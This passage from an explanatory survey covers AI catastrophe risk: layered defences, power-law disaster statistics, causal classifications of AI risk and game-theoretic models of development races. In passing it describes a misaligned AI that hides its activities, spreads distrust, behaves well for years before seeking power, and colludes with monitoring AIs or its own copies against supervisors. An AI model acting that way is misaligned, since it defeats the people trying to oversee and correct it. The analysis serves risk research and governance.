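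The formula is a simple way to organise such estimates, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model how the layers affect one another. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. The formula also covers only extinction, not other kinds of existential catastrophe.

#### Why AI could be harder to contain

AI systems could weaken the second layer in particular. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a growing disaster is hard to stop if it hinders cooperation, doesn't look dangerous at first, or develops very quickly. A misaligned AI system could spread distrust among the people trying to stop it, hide its activities, and act faster than they could meet to discuss it.

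The third layer depends even more on the cause. For an AI system that hunted down survivors, e might be close to 100%, and stored food would make little difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending heavily on a layer that is almost certain to fail. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they recommend investing in deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead. By the same reasoning, most of the effort against a hostile superintelligence should go into prevention and early response.

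### What the sizes of past disasters suggest

Statistics on past disasters offer another way to study how catastrophes grow. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson's chapter in the 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, starts from the observation that the sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law. The probability that a disaster exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−a), where the exponent a depends on the kind of disaster, so each tenfold increase in size divides that probability by 10^a. If a is 0.5, about 32% of the disasters that exceed any given size also exceed ten times that size, compared with only about 3% if a is 1.5.

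Larger disasters are rarer, but each one does more harm. Disasters in the next tenfold range of sizes are 10^a times rarer and ten times as harmful, so together they contribute 10^(1−a) times as much expected harm. For a = 0.5 this factor is about 3.2, and for a = 1.5 it is about 0.32. Suppose disasters that kill between 100 and 1,000 people cause an average of 100 deaths a year. The larger ones would then contribute:

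| Deaths per disaster | Average deaths a year if a = 0.5 | Average deaths a year if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 316 | 32 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 3,162 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 10,000 | 1 |

In the middle column, the rarest disasters cause more than two thirds of deaths, so a government that prepared only for the disasters it sees every year would ignore most of the danger. In the last column, the smallest disasters cause more than two thirds of deaths, so it makes sense to prepare for them first. If a is 1, every range contributes the same number of deaths.

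Extending the calculation to extinction gives a very uncertain result. The world's population is about 8,000 times a million, so the share of disasters with over a million deaths that would kill everyone is 8,000^(−a). That is about 1.1% if a is 0.5 and about 1.4 in a million if a is 1.5, which differ by a factor of 8,000. Too few disasters have killed over a million people to determine a precisely.

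The power law must stop holding at some point, because no disaster can kill more people than exist, and it may stop holding before extinction. The last survivors would probably be the most isolated and best prepared, so they could be much harder to kill than earlier victims. The true probability of extinction would then be lower than the power law implies. But a disaster that destroyed the systems people depend on for food and medicine could kill far more people than its direct effects, which would make the true probability higher. Hanson was particularly interested in this kind of social collapse.

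A more basic difficulty is that an exponent calculated from wars or earthquakes describes only those events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Historical data cover only the first group, and an AI takeover would be in the second at best.

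Carpenter and colleagues propose that some people write detailed scenarios and that insurance specialists independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Such exercises can reveal losses that nobody had considered, but the resulting probabilities are still judgements.

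### The "normal technology" objection

In all of these accounts, society fails to interrupt a disaster while it is still growing. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary safeguards can usually prevent this failure. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations needed time to adapt. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, so AI systems would need a record of reliable performance in less critical work before anyone let them run a power grid.

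Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without aligning them perfectly. Engineers can restrict a system's access, monitor it and install mechanisms that shut it down when something goes wrong. Many defences don't depend on the AI model. For example, a good email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when prevention fails. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would create single points of failure.

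If they are right, Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step is probably too high. A system that caused a billion dollars of damage would lose its access long before the damage reached a trillion. Kasirzadeh's scenario would also be less likely, because banks, courts and security teams would repair much of the damage before the next shock. Her example of automated trading partly supports this, since stock exchanges responded to sudden crashes with rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" measures that could slow or stop a growing disaster.

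One reply is that dangerous AI systems can cause harm before anyone adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Slow adoption limits the damage from systems that people trust too much, but it gives less protection against systems that break into computer networks. The breach also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because containment failed and the incident was still far from a global catastrophe.

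Carlsmith's work suggests a further reply. Most safeguards developed for accidents are designed for failures that don't adapt to them. A misaligned system could behave well for years after people began using it, because seeking power openly would not yet be worth the risk. Its good record would then be a reason to give it more access, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that monitoring and limited permissions don't rely on a system's good behaviour, and that other AI systems can help with the monitoring. Whether these measures work depends on how capable the system is compared with the people and AI systems monitoring it.

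The objection is persuasive for today's AI systems, because their failures have been limited and better security would prevent many of them. It is much less persuasive for superintelligence, because ordinary resilience has had its successes against technologies that never tried to defeat it.

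## Coordination failure and how it differs from misuse and malfunction

Researchers sort the dangers of AI by cause as well as by size. Most classifications cover people who deliberately use AI to cause harm and AI systems that malfunction. Some disasters fit neither category, because nobody wants the harm and every AI system works as its builders intended.

### Classifications by cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that the labels "misuse" and "accident" draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system failed. They add a structural perspective, which examines how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology. To tell the causes apart, they ask whether the risk would have been much lower if one person or organisation had acted differently, for example if an engineer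 had been more careful or a criminal had not acted. If so, the cause was an accident or misuse. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause was structural.

In early 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but anyone in that job would have faced the same pressure.

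Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, draw a different lesson from the crash. They accept that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, but they think most have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. They would improve the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. Better recognition would have helped little if the car had already detected the victim in time.

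Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes in a grid. The rows give the level of the AI, from today's narrow systems to a "mature" AI that has taken over the world. The columns give the kind of agency behind the catastrophe, such as human error, human terror, the AI's own goals or the interaction of many agents. When many agents interact, each can act rationally and still contribute to an outcome that is bad for the group and hard to escape, as in an arms race. Turchin and Denkenberger think only measures that affect all of society, such as regulation, can prevent this, because controlling any one agent is not enough.

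Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks such as a weak safety culture, and rogue AIs that people can't control. Bengio and colleagues use three groups, namely malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The four schemes correspond roughly as follows:

| Classification | Deliberate harm | Faults and accidents | Wider conditions |
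|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human terror, AI that serves malevolent people | Human error, AI errors, non-aligned AI | Interaction of many agents |

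The entries in the last column differ widely. Bengio and colleagues say systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society, and give effects on jobs and human autonomy as examples. They mention the pressure to put speed before safety separately, as an obstacle to managing risks. Job losses need not be a coordination failure, because employers may gain from them and would refuse to sign an agreement to prevent them. The European Union's AI Act adds to the confusion by using "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm, whatever its cause.

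Categories of this kind also overlap. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anybody intends the harm and whether a single agent or the interaction of several produces it. This makes it easy to describe a harm that is both an accident and the result of competition.

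#### Cause and size

Turchin and Denkenberger counted only catastrophes that cause human extinction or end civilization, and they still found scenarios for every column of their grid. Catastrophes of the same size can therefore have very different causes. The same kind of cause can also lead to harms of very different sizes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example of a structural cause is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking schedules forced governments to choose quickly between full mobilisation and none, which on one prominent interpretation helped to bring about the First World War. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, structural pressures contributed to one death in the Uber case and to millions in the war.

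Intentions are also a poor guide to the size of a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800. Some causes may still produce large disasters more often than others.

### Three games with different remedies

In a coordination failure, something prevents the parties from agreeing on a better joint course of action or from sticking to it. The right remedy depends on the obstacle, and simple games show how these obstacles differ.

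Suppose companies A and B are both building a superintelligence. Each can be Careful and test its systems thoroughly, or be Fast and skip tests to finish sooner. In the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither company would do better by changing only its own choice.

#### The prisoner's dilemma

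| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is Fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by being Fast whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B is Careful and 2 instead of 1 if B is Fast. The same holds for B. In the only equilibrium, both are Fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were Careful.

Promises don't help, because each company does best by breaking its own. The remedy is to change the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 for being Fast would reduce the payoff of 4 to 2.5 and the payoff of 2 to 0.5, which makes Careful the better choice in both cases. But somebody has to detect violations and collect the fine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries, unlike companies within one country, have no authority above them to do this. They also note that countries have sometimes cooperated anyway, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal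 Protocol on the ozone layer.

If the companies face the same choice every year, retaliation can replace a fine. Suppose A cheats once and B responds by being Fast from then on. A gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. If A gives each year d times the weight of the year before, its later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d/(1 − d). If d is at least 0.5, this total is at least 1, which is enough to deter cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, cautions that such results require patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and argues that these conditions don't hold in AI development. A race to superintelligence might also end with a winner so powerful that the loser could no longer retaliate.

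#### The assurance game

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is Fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both companies think haste is so dangerous that they would rather be Careful together than win by being Fast. The game, also known as a stag hunt, has two equilibria, one in which both are Careful and one in which both are Fast. Neither company wants to exploit the other, but each may be Fast because it expects the other to be.

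If A thinks B will be Careful with probability p, A can expect 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from being Careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from being Fast, so Careful is better if p is above 50%. The remedy is therefore reassurance, for example through inspections that let each company see what the other is doing, and no fine is necessary. But inspections won't help if B's managers think haste is safe, because B's payoffs are then different.

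#### Chicken

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A is Fast | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, one hasty project is tolerable but two would be a disaster for both companies. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game has two equilibria in which one company chooses Fast and the other gives way, and each company wants to be the Fast one. Each therefore has a reason to commit publicly to Fast, but if both do, the result is disaster. In a third equilibrium, each company chooses Fast at random half the time, so disaster occurs in a quarter of cases.

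A rule about who gives way would prevent this, especially with compensation. If the Fast company paid the Careful one 1 unit, both would end up with 3. Reassurance, however, makes chicken more dangerous, because A does better by being Fast if it is more than 50% sure that B will be Careful. The right remedy therefore depends on which game the parties are playing.

#### Which game is an AI race?

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks framed as games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, about autonomous weapons, a defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival state holds back. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work as saying that the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and it fell behind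 as a result. If he meant what he said, those preferences are closer to an assurance game, such as the stag hunt.

A similar dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at most intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they underestimate the risks and overestimate the benefits. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, racing is not in a country's own interest, and correcting mistaken beliefs about the payoffs could achieve a lot without enforcement.

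A race is not necessarily a coordination failure. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 points each if both choose Unsafe and 1 each if both choose Safe. Both prefer the unsafe outcome, so neither would want an agreement to avoid it. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the accumulated risk. Once p is above 9/68, or about 13%, both would be better off if both chose Safe, though Unsafe still earns more points in every round.

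### Failed bargains and harmful acts by one party

Parties can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. Suppose A and B both want to merge their projects and would gain from doing so, but each insists on 60% of the profits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) names two widely recognised causes of costly conflict: uncertainty about what the other side will do, and the inability to commit credibly to a peaceful agreement. States can go to war for these reasons even when both would have preferred a settlement. Better information, a mediator or a guarantee from a third party may help.

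A harmful act by one party can defeat coordination among everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills to speed up medicine, even though other teams think terrorists might use it, so that the least cautious team decides for all of them. Turchin and Denkenberger describe people who accept a small probability of disaster for personal gain and ignore how many others are doing the same. If a hundred laboratories each ran an independent 1% risk of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

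Even if ninety-nine of a hundred laboratories trust one another not to take a risk, the hundredth can still take it. Stopping it requires a rule that binds every laboratory and someone with the power to enforce that rule. If most of the laboratories would have accepted such a rule but could not establish it, a disaster caused by the hundredth is a coordination failure as well as that laboratory's fault.

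### The list by Bostrom and colleagues

Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways coordination could fail catastrophically during the transition. For example, superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device", perhaps a biological one, that is cheap and easy to build once invented. Containing it could require extreme forms of global agreement, surveillance and restraint, since one user would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

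They also think developers might race to build superintelligence first. In a race, developers might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait while engineers install and test control methods, and reject methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse.

Such a race is a race to the bottom, in which each party gives up a protection because its rivals do. Another concerns the welfare of artificial minds, if some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. A country that banned the mistreatment of digital workers could lose business to countries that allowed it, until few such laws were left. Without effective global coordination, evolutionary pressures might also push development in directions that nobody chose or could avoid.

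This list doesn't include war as a separate item, although war can also be a coordination failure, as the failed bargain shows. Bostrom and colleagues explain how the listed failures could happen and consider them "comparatively plausible" during the transition, but they don't estimate how probable any of them is.

They suggest improving existing institutions step by step, and solving today's global problems partly as practice for harder ones. A more radical option is to favour development that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Such an actor could enforce the fine in a prisoner's dilemma and stop a reckless laboratory. But nobody could force it to give up its power afterwards, so this option would reduce the risk of coordination failure but increase the risk of lock-in.

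#### How turbulence frays agreements

Bostrom and colleagues expect existing agreements to weaken under very turbulent conditions. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen even if the parties are as patient as before. Suppose each company gives next year's payoff 90% of the weight of this year's, well above the 50% needed to deter cheating. Now suppose there is a 50% chance every year that new technology will make the agreement unworkable, for example because inspectors can no longer tell which computers are being used to train dangerous systems. The benefit of keeping the agreement for another year then has a weight of only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, so each company does better by cheating at once.

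An agreement can end merely because its parties expect turbulence, before any new technology has undermined it. Treaties that the parties can update quickly would be more robust, but international rule-making is usually slow.

### Failures among AI systems

Coordination failures can involve AI agents as well as humans. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want, as when two pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

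An experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention is safe if everyone follows it, so testing either model alone would not have revealed the danger.

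As evidence on conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another study, language models controlled eight simulated nations, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation even though peaceful options were available. These models are several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. But more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because they are better at pursuing goals that clash with one another's or with ours.

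Aligning every agent with its owner would not prevent conflict, since two states with perfectly obedient AI generals could still fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid. The remedy would be an agreement between the states. Miscoordination, by contrast, can happen between agents with the same owner, even when no humans disagree.

Collusion is the opposite problem, because the agents coordinate too well. Safety methods that use one AI system to check another fail if the two cooperate against their supervisors. A treaty between humans would not have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face breach from coordinating. AI systems may also cooperate more easily than people do. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, an agent could reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so choose Careful. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning as a possible way to avoid conflict,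 but it could also help copies of a misaligned system collude.

### Does the term explain too much?

Suppose the world's only project to build a superintelligence has no deadline, but its engineers make a mistake in the system's objective that nobody notices, and the system kills everyone. This is a malfunction and not a coordination failure because, although everyone would have preferred a different outcome, no agreement to act on what people knew would have prevented this one. The remedy is better alignment research.

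If a rival had been six months behind, the project might have skipped a three-month test that would have found the mistake. An agreement to run the test could then have saved everyone, including the rival. The disaster would have been both a malfunction and a coordination failure, and either better engineering or a treaty might have prevented it.

A sole developer who knowingly accepts a 10% chance of killing everyone is harder to classify. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share in that risk. If only the developer counts as a party, there is no coordination failure. If everyone at risk counts, the case looks like an enormous coordination failure, because most parties would have wanted to stop the project. But by that reasoning any murder is also a coordination failure, because most people would have agreed to prevent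 it.

To keep the term useful, anyone who calls an event a coordination failure should be able to say which parties failed to coordinate, what they could have done together given what they knew, and what prevented them. If several governments knew about the developer's plans and could have stopped the project only by acting together, but each held back because it hoped for a share of the profits, that is a coordination failure among governments. If one government could have stopped the project under its own laws and neglected to, it is an ordinary failure of regulation.

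The term "structural" can also obscure who is to blame. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company that skips safety tests may say that its rivals left it no choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company is at least right about its incentives. In an assurance game, the excuse works only if the company had good reason to expect its rivals to be Fast, and it is weak if the company never asked them whether they would accept a joint limit.

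## Racing ahead of safety

Suppose company A expects to finish a superintelligent system six months before company B. A can spend five of those months on safety tests and still finish first. If B catches up to within one month, A must give up nearly all the tests or risk losing.

The same pressure can lead A to spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for control methods and reject safeguards that hurt performance, as Bostrom and colleagues warned. For example, if monitoring slows A's system by 20%, customers may switch to B, so A has a reason to turn the monitoring off. B then has to compete with a faster system and may do the same.

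Researchers have built formal models to find out when this pressure leads to disaster. Their results conflict on some practical questions, such as whether developers should know how far their rivals have got, and whether the prospect of a very large catastrophe would slow a race. Most of these conflicts come from different assumptions in the models.

### A race in which teams choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

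A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The team has no reason to cut safety further once the gain equals the loss, which happens at

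s = μ/(en)

If this number is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

#### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

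| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

To see why knowledge can hurt, suppose everyone knows that A's capability is 0.1 higher than B's, and e is 1. B can overtake A by choosing a safety level just over 0.1 below A's. If A's level is 0.5, B can win with a level of almost 0.4, and B prefers a 40% chance of success to certain defeat. B gives up only when A's level falls to 0.1. A therefore chooses 0.1 and wins the race, with a 90% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

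A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low. The most capable team wins, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities are enough to make a reckless winner likely.

The pattern has exceptions. In the last row of the table, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Extra teams nearly always increase the risk of disaster. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk, because at least one team will probably be strong enough to win safely.

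Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and building trust, all of which reduce the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e). They also point out that secrecy, which often lowers the risk in their model, makes trust harder to build. The model can't show how much this matters, because each team chooses its safety level only once and so can't slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't.

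### Racing and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other continuously. They wrote the paper in September, soon after Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to "pace the frontier", and they ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention.

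At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past development, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster arrives at hazard rate λ and ends both firms' profits forever.

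A firm's profits are proportional to exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. If the frontier is already above the threshold, a pause leaves the danger in place until safety catches up.

#### The case of a constant hazard

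The model is easiest to follow if the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. They can pace, which means advancing together at speed g and staying on the threshold forever, or they can both race forever. If r is the rate at which they discount future profits, the value of each course per unit of current profit is

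Pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the extra growth that both firms get from racing together, and λ is the rate of disaster that racing brings. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster a year if time is measured in years.

A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If this firm slows down, it loses growth from its own progress but its rival's progress still eats into its profits, so slowing down costs (1 − g)α. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. This cutoff is then 0.15, and there are three regimes:

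| Hazard | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing | Slowing down pays only if the rival slows down too |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing | Slowing down pays even if the rival keeps racing |

Even at a low hazard of 0.02, two firms that race forever will certainly cause a disaster eventually, after 50 years on average. Both firms still prefer racing to pacing, so the race is not a coordination failure between them, though it may be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms that also cared about society's losses would be more willing to pace. Better communication between the firms wouldn't help in this case, but a law or tax that made racing less profitable might.

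In the middle regime, the firms are in much the same position as players in an assurance game. They both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a leader that is sure its rival won't slow down will race to avoid it. The firms can sustain pacing by agreeing that both will race forever if either departs from the safe path.

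Faster progress on safety makes firms more willing to slow down, because they then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.06. Safety research therefore helps both by raising the threshold and by changing what rivals want to do. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain possible no matter how close g gets to 1.

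Two firms that would have kept to the threshold if they had started on it may also race once they are too far above it. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and r is 0.15, so that pacing from the threshold is worth 10 and racing about 6.7. If both firms are already above the threshold, they must first pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits don't grow and the danger continues. By the same formulas, the pause is not worthwhile if it would take longer than about 3.2 years.

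#### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. In their model, a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

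With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.06, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about one year. At a hazard of 0.10, the lag can be almost six years. Above 0.15, they can sustain pacing with any lag, but racing remains possible because neither firm can immediately see the other slow down. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR work inside the company.

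*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which fast monitoring also helps firms stop. A firm that stops in this model cannot start again, so it has to count on its rival seeing that it has stopped and then stopping too. If monitoring is very noisy, the rival learns of the stop too slowly, and both firms may race until disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning the belief that the rival is rational. With low trust, racing to ruin is the only equilibrium, but with intermediate trust the firms may instead stop immediately.

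Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because their teams can't react to one another. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety, and nothing it does afterwards can persuade the rival to be more careful. Their teams also learn only how capable a rival is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn both that and whether the rival is slowing down. An inspection that confirmed a pause without revealing exact capabilities might provide much of the benefit with less of the danger.

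In the September model, safety is simplified to progress at the same speed whatever the firms do, so racing takes no researchers away from safety work. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies would disagree about whether today's systems were already above it, and any company that thought they were still below it would see no reason to slow down.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

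In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, more danger makes firms more careful. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way.

Two players decide whether to deploy an AI system worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the first player gets its value. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

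First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other player: −(1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. For example, let V be 50, π be 80%, I be 10 and D be 400. The first player expects −50 and the second −80, so a player does better by deploying first, even at an expected loss. If D were 4,000, the payoffs would be −770 and −800, and the advantage of going first would still be 30. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 112.5 if D is 400, and from 12.5 to about 1,010 if D is 4,000.

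The argument is even stronger for a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With D at 400, coming second is worth −120 rather than −80, so the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 70. With D at 4,000, the advantage is 430. Such a developer has more reason to race the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, even if its confidence that it is more careful is mistaken.

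#### Tan and Roussel on the same table

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about states. In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which removes the risk, or to race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. They find that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in both states' interest if the catastrophe is bad enough.

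A simplified version with two equally capable states shows where the disagreement lies. Victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If only one state races, it wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. The entries are A's expected payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| A races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

In the right-hand column, A suffers the same loss from the catastrophe whether it races or pauses, so it is better off racing however large C is, which is Tan's result. In the left-hand column, there is no danger unless A creates it, and A is better off pausing once C exceeds about 2.3. Above that value, both states can keep to a moratorium if each expects the other to. Tan therefore disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether a rival would go ahead if one state held back.

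Tan makes the same point about a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says their players choose before the race begins, whereas his assume their rival will accelerate. That seems a fair description, but it also limits his conclusion, because if neither player deployed in the example above, neither would lose anything, and both would prefer that to −50.

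Tan's cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. But in his model, a system becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. If the rival deployed a year later, its system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe, so the two terms would no longer cancel and the size of D would be a reason to wait.

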